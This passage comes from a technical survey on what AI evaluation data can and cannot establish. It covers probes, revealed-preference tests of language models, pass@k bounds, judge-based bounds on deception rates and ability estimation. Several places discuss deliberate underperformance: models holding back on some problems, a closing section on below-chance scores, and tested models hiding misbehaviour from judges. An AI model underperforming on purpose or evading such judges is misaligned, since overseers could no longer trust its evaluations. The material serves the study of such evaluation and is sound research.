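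The decoded map also makes some moves wrong that are optimal on the true grid. On 15 × 15 grids, 21.3% of moves were wrong on the true grid, and 60.1% of those (12.8% of all moves) were optimal on the decoded map. But 21.5% of moves were wrong on the decoded map, and 61.1% of those (13.1% of all moves) were optimal on the true grid. Using the decoded map therefore explained about as many errors as it created. On 7 × 7 grids, it explained errors in 1.3% of moves and created them in 8.6%. If the probe had decoded the model's beliefs accurately and the model had acted on them, the decoded map should have predicted its moves better than the true grid did.

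Some of the errors that the decoded maps explain are probably coincidences too, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid. One could check this by comparing each move with a map decoded from a different run. Arghal and colleagues found that the maps accounted for more moves when they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal. The improvement may reflect real uncertainty in the model, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

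Another probe predicted the model's next moves from its activations. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contain some information about a route several steps long. This is evidence against the model reacting to one square at a time, but a model heading for a key would presumably have a route too.

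### What a probe adds to the identified set

The impossibility theorem for planners and rewards assumes that the observer sees only the policy. Activations provide more information, since two models can make the same moves while representing different things. A reliable probe could therefore distinguish a model that misreads the grid from one that reads it correctly but goes elsewhere.

On the largest grids, 21.3% of moves are wrong, and an evaluator who ignores the probe can attribute anywhere from none to all of them to false beliefs. If the decoded map is exactly what the model believes and acts on, false beliefs explain 12.8 percentage points, and the other 8.5 must come from something else, such as poor planning or a different aim. An inaccurate probe could make the 12.8-point estimate too high or too low. Without a limit on the probe's errors, the share due to false beliefs could again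 be anywhere from none to all.

The evaluator also has to assume that the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe can pick up information that has no effect on behaviour, or compute an answer that the model never computes. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by *activation patching*, replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a run where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only when they patched at the part of the prompt describing the grid or just before the answer, and the decoded maps came from neither place. The information that guides the model may be spread over many layers, as they suggest, but these results don't show that the model navigates by the map they decoded.

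Calculating which moves are optimal on the decoded map requires assuming an objective, in this case that the model wants to reach the goal square in the fewest steps. The experiment then tests whether false beliefs can explain the moves that don't fit that objective. A model with an accurate map and a preference for detours could make some of the same moves. The probe can locate the square marked as the goal, but it doesn't measure how much the model wants to get there. As Rajcic and Søgaard stress, the observer still has to choose which objectives to test.

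## Tests of whether a language model's choices are consistent

The tower and maze experiments each started with a goal and measured how well the model pursued it. Economists can test whether any goal at all fits an agent's choices. Their method, *revealed preference*, compares choices from several *budgets*, where a budget is the set of bundles of goods the agent can afford at given prices. If the agent buys one bundle when another would have cost no more, it likes the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, and the agent always prefers more goods to fewer, it must strictly prefer the bundle it bought.

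*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example in which two choices conflict. The table shows this example scaled up to a budget of 100 points.

| Budget | Price of A | Price of B | What the agent buys | What its other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is cheap | 0.5 | 1 | 40 A and 80 B | 50 |
| B is cheap | 1 | 0.5 | 100 A | 80 |

When A is cheap, the agent buys the mixed bundle even though the all-A bundle would have left it with 50 points to spend, so it must prefer the mixed bundle. When B is cheap, it buys the all-A bundle even though the mixed bundle would have left it with 20 points, which implies the opposite preference, so no single ranking of the two bundles can explain both choices.

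The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such conflicts, including those across a chain of choices. If the chain reveals that x is at least as good as y, the agent must never buy y when x would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them, where every bundle must have a better one arbitrarily close to it. Without this condition, complete indifference would explain any choices, as it did under the rationality bounds on rewards.

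The proof turns the search for a utility function into a list of inequalities that a computer can check. Each bundle t needs a value uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra point in that budget, such that for every other bundle s

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices).

No values can fit the example, because the all-A bundle would have to be worth at least 50λ less than the mixed bundle, and the mixed bundle at least 20λ less than the all-A bundle (with a separate λ for each budget).

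### Efficiency and objective as a joint set

Few agents pass exactly, so economists measure how far they fall short with Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. Shrinking every budget to a fraction e of its size before comparing bundles removes comparisons that involve only small savings. The index is the highest e at which no conflict remains. In the example it is 0.8, because below that level the mixed bundle no longer counts as affordable when B is cheap. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that exact ties can produce an index of 1 even when the choices violate the axiom, but drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this.

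Efficiency can also be calculated for a single objective. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) takes the least money that would have bought a bundle as good as the chosen one and divides it by the money spent. Suppose a unit of A and a unit of B are worth the same to the agent. The mixed bundle has 120 units, and 120 units of A would have cost 60 points when A was cheap, so that choice was 60% efficient. The all-A bundle has 100 units, and 100 units of B would have cost 50 points when B was cheap, so that choice was 50% efficient. The agent's efficiency under this objective is the lower figure, 50%.

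Pairing every utility function with its efficiency gives a joint set of objectives and degrees of rationality. An evaluator who assumes a minimum efficiency keeps only the pairs that meet that minimum. The last column covers agents for whom a unit of A is always worth the same number of units of B.

| Lowest efficiency allowed | Bundle the agent may prefer | Value of a unit of A, in units of B |
|---|---|---|
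| 1 | No objective fits | None |
| 0.7 | Mixed only | None |
| 0.55 | Mixed only | 1.10 to 1.14 |
| 0.4 | Either | 0.8 to 2 |
| 0.25 | Either | 0.5 to 8 |

The set grows as the evaluator tolerates more inefficiency, just as the feasible reward set did. It also depends on which objectives the evaluator considers. If the evaluator considers only utility functions with a constant rate of exchange between A and B, the best possible efficiency is about 0.56, although other utility functions come arbitrarily close to 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) makes similar comparisons for choices under uncertainty. A family of utility functions that includes expected utility as a special case always has an index at least as high as expected utility alone.

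Afriat's efficiency index gives the most favourable figure for the agent's efficiency. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show that a value of 0.9 means the agent overspends by at most about 10% on any choice under some utility function, but by at least about 10% on one or more choices under every well-behaved utility function. The agent may overspend by far more under its real objective.

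Echenique also shows that agents can have the same index even if their preferences change at very different rates. In his example, one shopper acts on the same preferences in nine periods out of ten, and another switches between two sets of preferences every period. Both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict, not the number of conflicts. A language model could likewise score 0.8 because it has one objective with a rare lapse or because it alternates between two objectives.

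### What language models score

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now of historical interest. The model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, with new random prices each time. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The table shows the average index.

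| Goods | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The original prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units", and the reworded one used "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets were the same, so an agent with a fixed objective and perfect planning would have bought the same bundles. In the last column, the model picked from eleven bundles on the budget line instead of naming its own. People's scores also fell in these two conditions, but by less.

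Either the model had no stable objective or the new wording made it worse at pursuing one, perhaps because it now had to divide by the price. An evaluator can attribute the result to the planner by assuming that wording cannot change the objective, but this assumption is an exclusion restriction that can't be confirmed from the scores.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on choices between two portfolios. Each model was given the expected return and standard deviation of both portfolios and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The tests check related consistency conditions, but they don't produce efficiency indices because the choices aren't budget choices.

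Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Most rankings were also transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for several others. The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. Adding a third portfolio worse than the other two should not change the odds between those two. A model whose odds stayed the same would score 1, but scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Seven open-weight models also saw each pair in both orders. They picked the same position both times, and so switched portfolios, in none of the pairs where one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those that were about equally good.

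Buchanan and Foster then fitted each model's choices with

value = return − c × (return² + standard deviation²),

where c measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive c, and the largest was nearly four times the smallest. But presenting the options to Llama 3.1 8B as a compact list reduced its c from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Consider a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 50%, against one with 4% and 10%. The fitted equations imply that Llama would pick the riskier one 34% of the time with the original wording and 53% with the list. Gemma 4 31B was much steadier, with c between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings.

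The instability supports Rawat's view (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, 2026) that such tests are useful diagnostics of a trained model but not evidence that it has a stable utility function. The evidence of a stable attitude to risk is better for a model like Gemma 4, but only within this one kind of question.

### How easily could a model pass?

A passing score is weak evidence of consistency if random choices would usually pass too. The *power* of a test is the share of random choosers who fail it. In the example with goods A and B, a third of each budget line lies inside the other budget, and two choices conflict only if both fall in those stretches. Someone who picked a point at random on each line would therefore fail one time in nine and pass 89% of the time. If the evaluator accepts any efficiency of at least 0.8, that pass rate rises to 96%. If both budgets had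 the same relative prices, no choices that used up the budget could conflict, and the test would have no power.

Adding budgets makes the test harder to pass by chance, because a choice from each new budget can conflict with the choices from any of the others. Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on their 25 budgets and found that 99.9% violated the axiom, so GPT-3.5's scores are unlikely to be luck.

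A test with high power against random choice can still fail to detect a model that follows a simple rule. A model that always put 50 points on each good would get an index of 1. It would also pass Chen and colleagues' second check, that the model buys less of a good when its relative price rises, because 50 points buy fewer units at a higher price.

GPT-3.5's estimated preferences suggest a slightly different rule. Suppose a point buys two units of A or one of B, and the model splits its points two to one between A and B to match the numbers in the prompt. An agent maximising √A + √B, a utility function with a weight of 0.5 on each good and a curvature of 0.5, would make exactly the same choices. The estimates for GPT-3.5 were close to these values for all four kinds of goods, with weights from 0.501 to 0.512 and curvatures from 0.466 to 0.520, while people's estimates varied widely. It seems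 more likely that the model applied much the same arithmetic to every prompt than that it valued a stranger's money almost exactly as it valued its own, and meat almost exactly as it valued tomatoes. But this arithmetic can't explain all of the model's choices, because matching the numbers in the reworded prompts would also have been consistent, and its choices there were not.

Random choices can be perfectly consistent if inconsistent draws are discarded. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) created 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing bundles at random and keeping a draw only if it caused no conflict with earlier ones. By Afriat's theorem, each shopper's whole history fits some utility function, although the bundles were not chosen to serve any goal.

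They used these histories to fine-tune Chronos-2, a model that forecasts time series, and then had it predict the choices of 154 real people. Fine-tuning towards the axiom cut its errors by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5 to 15 choices, even though only 20 of the people satisfied the axiom. This improvement in predicting other agents does not show whether the forecaster's own behaviour has an objective.

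### Consistent about what?

Buchanan and Foster also provide direct evidence that consistency scores don't reveal a model's objective. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards different attitudes to risk, with targets for c of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the fitted values of c were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both copies always chose the better portfolio when one was better on both counts, and their transitivity scores were 1 and 0.958. Yet in the choice between the 10% and 4% portfolios, the fitted equations imply that one copy would take the riskier option more than 99% of the time and the other about 2% of the time.

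A high index also doesn't show competence. Suppose a model wants only good B but splits its points equally between the two goods out of habit. Its index is 1, because a utility function that values both goods fits its choices perfectly. But it is 50% efficient by its own objective, since half the points would have bought the same amount of B. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers can also be consistent, just as it could pass the costly-learning conditions.

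Andrews proposes using such tests in training as well as evaluation, by penalising a model for the gap between its index and 1. The method needs no human labels, because the axiom concerns only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. Choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they are consistent with maximising some utility function, so if a model passes, no further analysis of the same choices could rule out that it is maximising one. Andrews stresses that the utility function could still be terrible.

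Such training would mainly help bound an objective indirectly. If a model reliably scored close to 1 across many wordings, an evaluator could defend a tight rationality bound for questions of that kind, and fewer utility functions would fit its answers. The evaluator would still need choices in which the suspected objectives lead to different answers, because how a model divides a budget between meat and tomatoes can't show whether avoiding retraining is one of the model's objectives.

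### From budget questions to agentic tasks

These choices may not predict what a model does on a long task with tools. The points in Chen and colleagues' prompts were worth nothing to GPT-3.5. The prompts also told it to act as a human decision maker, so the model may have been describing a person's choices. Andrews suggests testing consistency within one fixed role, since there is no clear reason to expect answers given in different roles to agree.

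Reasoning can change the preferences too. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the models explain their reasoning before answering, Llama 3.1 8B's c fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, while Gemma 2 9B's rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097. The bias towards one position in the list grew in all four. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the preferences they measured apply to longer chains of reasoning or to decisions outside portfolio choice.

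A more basic difficulty is that Afriat's theorem requires the observer to know what the agent could have chosen. A prompt about prices lists these options, but in an agentic task the budget, meaning the set of outcomes available to the agent, depends on the agent's competence.

Suppose a coding agent has two sessions of 100 minutes, and the prices in the first table are the minutes it needs to write a test (A) or fix a bug (B). It writes 40 tests and fixes 80 bugs in the first session, then writes 100 tests and fixes no bugs in the second. The evaluator finds a conflict because the first session's output would have taken only 80 minutes in the second session. But this is true only if the agent could have fixed a bug in half a minute in that session. If it would have needed a full minute, the same output would have taken 120 minutes, and there is no conflict. Because the agent fixed no bugs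 in the second session, the evaluator can't tell from its record whether the half-minute estimate was wrong.

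## Identified sets computed from evaluation data

Most evaluation records list which attempts succeeded, which responses a judge flagged and which questions each model got right, but they contain no prices or budgets. Evaluators use these records to infer things nobody observed, such as how a model would do with a thousand attempts or how often it actually misbehaves. In each case, we can work out how much the data alone narrow the range of possible answers and how much an added assumption narrows it further.

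### Success after more attempts than anyone ran

Evaluators often report *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a dangerous task, the figure for many attempts may matter more than for one, because a user can keep trying. Repeated attempts also help a little to separate ability from effort. They will soon reveal the ability of a model that tries on a random half of its runs, but not of one that always holds back on a certain problem, since it will fail that problem every time.

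Let p be the probability that one attempt at a problem succeeds. It varies between problems, and attempts at the same problem are independent. The first t attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^t, so the failure rate after t attempts is the average of (1 − p)^t over the problems. Pass@k is 1 minus this rate at t = k.

An evaluator who runs n attempts at each problem can directly estimate the failure rate after t attempts, for any t up to n. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts. If we pick four of those attempts at random, the chance that all four failed is 55%. Averaging this chance over the problems gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate after four attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance of this kind of estimate.

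Beyond n attempts, the failure rate is generally only bounded, however many problems the evaluator adds. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove this using *moments*, the averages of p, p², p³ and so on over the problems. Since

(1 − p)² = 1 − 2p + p²,

the failure rate after two attempts depends on the first two moments. The rate after three attempts also depends on the average of p³, and each further attempt brings in a higher power. The results of n attempts per problem determine the first n moments, but usually leave the higher ones some room to vary.

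Suppose a model attempts each problem twice. It fails both times on 30% of problems, succeeds once on 40% and succeeds twice on 30%. At least two populations of problems would produce these shares.

| Population of problems | Fail after 2 attempts | Fail after 3 | Fail after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth impossible (p = 0), the rest with p = 0.6 | 30% | 22% | 16.7% |
| One-sixth certain (p = 1), the rest with p = 0.4 | 30% | 18% | 0.5% |

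Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at each problem and solves 30% of the problems twice, 40% once and 30% not at all. Two populations of problems are among those that fit these results. In the first, the model always solves one sixth of the problems and has a 40% chance per attempt on each of the rest. In the second, it never solves one sixth and has a 60% chance per attempt on each of the rest. Testing a million more problems twice each would not distinguish the two populations, but a third attempt at each problem would. They are the extreme cases, so the sharp bounds on the share of problems still unsolved after ten attempts are 0.5% and 16.7%.

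Some results leave only one possibility. If the model had succeeded twice on half the problems and failed twice on the other half, with no mixed results, every p would have to be 0 or 1. The failure rate would then be 50% after any number of attempts.

The theorem treats the problems as a sample from a larger population. On a fixed list, each problem has its own success probability p, but 16 failures in 16 attempts are consistent with any p from 0 to about 17% at 95% confidence. Over 1,000 attempts, the model would never solve the problem if p were 0 and would almost certainly solve it at least once if p were 17%.

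Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that allows for sampling error. Let a and b be the ends of a 95% confidence interval for the share of problems on which all n attempts fail. Then, with at least 95% confidence,

a^(t/n) ≤ failure rate after t attempts ≤ b.

The upper bound holds because extra attempts can't increase failure. The lower bound is reached when every problem is equally hard. If a model fails all 16 attempts on 20 of 100 problems, the confidence interval for its failure rate after 16 attempts is 12.7% to 29.2%. The failure rate after 32 attempts is then between 1.6% and 29.2%, and after 1,000 attempts between practically zero and 29.2%. These bounds are wide partly because they don't take into account how often the model succeeded on the other problems. In the two-attempt example, they would be 0.2% and 30% even if the 30% were known exactly.

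### What 16 attempts reveal about 1,000

Singh and Singh then used a public data set with 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models. They treated the observed success rates as the true values of p and worked out what a test with unlimited problems but fewer attempts per problem could establish about failure after 1,000 attempts.

| Test and model | Failure after 16 attempts | Failure after 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
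|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.8% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the top of the range is about 1.5 times the bottom for CodeContests and over 2,600 times the bottom for the larger model on MATH.

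Problems with a p between about 1/1,000 and 1/n cause much of the difficulty. The model rarely solves them in n attempts, so they look nearly impossible, but it will solve many of them in 1,000. The width of the range also depends on the easier problems, so an evaluator has to calculate it and can't guess it from the number of hard ones. On GSM8K (school mathematics), all the failure after 1,000 attempts comes from one hard problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so the hard one stands out and the range is narrow. In an artificial test, Singh and Singh kept the hard problems fixed and changed only the success rates on the easy ones, which changed the relative width of the range computed from 16 attempts by a factor of 28.

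The narrow ranges in the last column were computed as if the evaluator knew the exact share of problems with each number of successes. A real test with 128 problems would estimate those shares only to within several percentage points, so its ranges would usually be wider.

### The true rate of a behaviour that a judge labels

In other evaluations, the outcome is uncertain. For example, a language model may label transcripts as deceptive or honest, but it makes mistakes, so the share it flags as deceptive can differ from the true rate.

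Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the share of transcripts a judge flags as deceptive places no limit on the true rate of deception unless we know something about the judge's accuracy. A judge that flags 10% of transcripts might be flagging them at random, and any true rate from 0 to 100% would then produce the same labels. Assuming that the judge flags deceptive transcripts at least as often as honest ones doesn't help, since a random judge satisfies that too. Adding judges doesn't help either, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Without more information, a method that always reports an interval and guarantees 95% coverage of the true rate must report the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

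Evaluators can learn about accuracy through *calibration*, which here means running the judge on transcripts with known labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of deceptive transcripts that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of honest ones that it doesn't. If sensitivity is at least a, specificity is at least b, and the judge flags a share w of the new transcripts, then

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ true rate ≤ w/a,

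with 0 and 1 as the outer limits.

Suppose the judge flags 10%, with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.95. The true rate is highest if the judge raises no false alarms and misses as many cases as the calibration allows, which gives 0.10/0.8 = 12.5%. It is lowest if the judge catches every case and raises as many false alarms as allowed, which gives 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. These bounds are sharp for yes-or-no labels.

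Rare behaviours are harder to establish. If this judge flagged only 4% of the transcripts, the lower bound would be 0, because false alarms alone could produce that many flags. If it flagged 0.1%, the evaluator would have to establish a specificity above 99.9% to show that the behaviour occurs at all. At 95% confidence, that takes about 3,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms.

The formula also assumes that the judge is at least this accurate on the new transcripts. That is doubtful if the evaluator wrote the labelled examples and the tested model is trying to hide what it does. Results from a single yes-or-no judge can't show that this assumption is false, because the lower bound never exceeds the upper bound. Adding a second judge sometimes reveals the error. If a second judge with the same claimed accuracy flagged 30% of the same transcripts, its lower bound would be 26%, which is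 above the first judge's upper bound of 12.5%. At least one of the accuracy claims would then be wrong.

### Three judges of toxicity

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 1,000 responses that experts had also labelled. The experts found 65.0% of them toxic. The three judge models, all now old, flagged 56.2% (GPT-4), 48.3% (GPT-4 Turbo) and 27.2% (Claude-2), and a majority vote would have flagged 48%.

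| What the evaluator uses | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Claude-2's labels | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's labels | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| GPT-4's labels | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| All three judges' labels | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| The same, allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| Only the number of flags on each response | 34.8% to 73.1% |

Every range contains the experts' figure. GPT-4's labels alone give the same bounds as all three judges, so the other two don't narrow the range here. Using only the number of flags nearly doubles the width, because the evaluator no longer knows which judge raised them and has to use the judges' average accuracy. Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic responses, which lowers that average a great deal. For another 28,194 responses, only the number of flags was available, and the bounds were 55.4% to 100%.

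These figures are somewhat favourable to the method because the accuracy estimates came from the same 1,000 responses. Chen and colleagues recommend calibrating on a separate sample.

Asking one judge the same question several times can narrow the bounds if the evaluator keeps the full distribution of answers. In a simulation where the judge was asked the question five times per response, it answered "toxic" 56.8% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both at least 70%, this average alone bounds the share of toxic responses between 38.3% and 81.2%. The full distribution rules out a share of 40%, for example. Even if the toxic responses were the 40% that the judge called toxic most often, it would have called the others toxic 34% of the time, more than the 30% that its specificity allows. Using the full distribution narrows the bounds to between 47.9% and 78.4%.

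### Separating tendencies from ability, question by question

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that psychologists use to estimate ability from individual test answers. In a standard version, the log-odds of a right answer equal a slope times the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so analysts must choose a zero point for the scale.

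Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who used the red and blue pots, adapted this model to tendencies such as risk aversion. Too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little, so they gave each question a band instead of a single difficulty. If θ is the model's tendency and the band runs from l to u, the probability of a right answer is proportional to

logistic(s × (θ − l)) × logistic(s × (u − θ)),

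where s controls how sharply success falls off. They scaled this to equal 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5 at its ends.

One question offers a certain $500, a certain $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. Its band is −1 to +3 on a scale from −3 (very risk-seeking) to +3 (very risk-averse), because only a strongly risk-seeking model should gamble. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 set the bands by applying a written rubric to each question, so the bands don't depend on the tested models' answers.

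When the researchers prompted models to show a tendency at seven strengths, the estimated tendency had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed strength in most cases. But when they told OpenAI's o1 to be as cautious as possible about answering beyond its knowledge, the estimate was −13.68, with a standard error of 393. The answers probably fitted any sufficiently extreme value about equally well.

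The estimates still separate tendency from ability only by assuming that every model can do the questions. A model that couldn't work out that the gamble is worth only $387 on average might choose it for the larger prize and so look risk-seeking. The rubric fixes the scale, so an error in its bands would shift the estimates even for a fully competent model.

The researchers also tested whether these tendencies help predict success on six existing benchmarks. They measured accuracy as the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Adding tendencies raised this probability by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, a small but statistically significant gain. On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

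### Why the level of ability needs an anchor

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, estimated eight abilities at once, including language, planning and social cognition. They used 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks, and two language models rated how much of each ability a question demands. The log-odds of success are

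intercept + combined margin.

The margin for each ability is the system's level minus the question's demand, and the combination of margins gives extra weight to the weakest. Raising all eight levels by 1 and lowering the intercept by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so more questions can reveal a system's relative strengths but not its overall level.

A simulation with 20 artificial systems confirmed this. With a separate intercept for each system, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for relative strengths but only 0.12 for overall level. When all the systems shared one intercept, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. Prunty and colleagues generated and analysed these data with the same model, so the simulation shows that the method works if the model is right. They leave it to future work to check whether real performance fits the model.

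This depends on the shared intercept, which also affects how we interpret effort. If a system has a tendency that lowers its log-odds of success by the same amount on every question, that tendency could appear as a lower intercept if the system had its own, but with a shared intercept it appears as lower overall ability.

Prunty and colleagues assume a shared intercept and estimate an average level of 3.70 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.38 for Gemini 3 Flash, a difference of 0.32. If the two intercepts can differ by up to 0.5, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.82, even without sampling error, so either system could be more able.

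Estimates of a system's relative strengths also depend on assumptions. The rubrics define demand levels separately for each ability, so level 4 for memory and level 4 for planning may not be equally hard. A system that held back only on questions that demand planning would look weak at planning, whichever intercept the evaluator used.

### Confidence intervals for a set or for a value

With real data, the ends of an identified set are estimates. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) distinguishes an interval that contains the whole set with 95% probability from one that contains the true value with 95% probability. The second interval is never wider and usually narrower.

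In the test where 40% of runs finished with a right answer and 20% crashed, the bounds on the success rate were 0.4 and 0.6. With 1,000 tasks, each bound has a standard error of about 0.0155. To cover the whole identified set, we extend both ends by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.370 to 0.630. To cover only the true value, we extend them by 1.64 standard errors, which gives 0.375 to 0.625. The smaller extension is enough because the true value can be close to only one end of a wide set, so only an error at that end is likely to exclude it.

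This argument fails when the set is narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. If hardly any runs crashed, 1.64 standard errors would cover the true value only about 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the number of standard errors, C, to satisfy

Φ(C + width/standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. C is 1.96 when the width is zero, about 1.68 when the width equals one standard error, and close to 1.64 for wide sets.

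Stoye's (2007) *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* points out that Imbens and Manski's (2004) general result implicitly assumes an unusually precise estimate of the identified set's width when the set is narrow. This assumption holds if the estimated lower bound can't exceed the estimated upper bound, as when crashed runs leave some scores missing, but it can fail when the two bounds are estimated from different samples.

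In the experiment with two levels of stakes, for example, the high-stakes score of 0.6 implied an ability of at least 0.6, while the low-stakes score and the assumption of 80% effort implied at most 0.5. With 100 tasks in each condition, the standard errors of these bounds are about 0.049 and 0.061. Lowering the lower bound and raising the upper bound by 1.64 standard errors gives an interval from 0.52 to 0.60, which looks precise only because the original bounds contradict each other.

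As a remedy, *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) proposes adding a second range to the usual interval. When the bounds come from separate samples, this range is an average of the two bounds, weighted by their standard errors, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors of that average. The final interval includes everything in either range. Here the average is 0.56 and the final interval runs from 0.48 to 0.63. If the assumption about effort is false, though, the interval covers a weighted average of the bounds, which may differ from the model's ability.

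Evaluators who fit models by drawing simulated parameter values commonly report the middle 90% of the draws. But in one example in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016), such intervals covered the identified set only about 66% of the time.

### Reporting estimates, bounds and forecasts separately

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates, identified sets and model-based forecasts as separate kinds of evidence. The table separates them for the two-attempt test and the judge of deception, and omits sampling error.

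| Question | Direct estimate | Bounds | Forecast from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail after ten attempts? | It fails both of two attempts on 30% of problems | 0.5% to 16.7% | 3.8%, if p follows a beta distribution |
| How often is the model deceptive? | The judge flags 10% | 5.3% to 12.5%, given minimum accuracy | 6.7%, if sensitivity is exactly 0.8 and specificity exactly 0.95 |

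The beta distribution, a common choice for modelling probabilities, reproduces the 30%, 40% and 30% exactly. The two populations that give 0.5% and 16.7% also do this, so a perfect fit to the two-attempt data is no reason to prefer the beta distribution's 3.8%.

On the Llama data, forecasts of this kind from 64 attempts were moderately too high for MATH. For the smaller model, the forecast was 8.7% and the actual figure was about 6.6%. For GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001% and the actual figure was about 0.2%, because a smooth distribution fitted to the easy problems gave almost no probability to a problem as hard as the hardest one. An evaluator who relied on the GSM8K forecast would have greatly underestimated how often the model fails. Running more attempts on a random sample of the problems would test such a forecast directly.

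## Deliberate underperformance in experiments and in risk reports

If a model fails on purpose every time, giving it more attempts won't expose this, so its score is still only a lower bound on its competence unless the evaluator assumes some minimum effort.

On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses can make even that lower bound too high. We can correct for them, and the same correction can expose some deliberate failures.

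### Scores below chance

One way forensic psychologists test for faked memory loss is to ask many questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

The method extends to language models. Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question. It knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gives the right answer to a share h of those. It guesses on the rest and is right a quarter of the time. Then

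score = k × h + (1 − k)/4.

A score of 10% is well below the 25% that guessing would produce. The smallest k that fits this score has h = 0, meaning the model gives a wrong answer to every question it knows, and all its right answers are lucky guesses. Then (1 − k)/4 = 0.1, so k = 0.6 and the model must know at least 60% of the answers.

| Score | Share of answers the model knows | Share of those it gives correctly |
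|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 60% to 100% | 0% to 10% |
| 25% | 0% to 100% | 25%, unless it knows nothing |
| 40% | 20% to 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 70% | 60% to 100% | 70% to 100% |

Scores of 10% and 70% imply the same minimum knowledge. A score of 25% is the least informative because it fits any amount of knowledge. The upper limit on knowledge is 100% in every row because the table includes no assumption about effort.

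Short tests can produce low scores by chance. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a 9% chance of getting two or fewer right out of 20, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer right out of 100.

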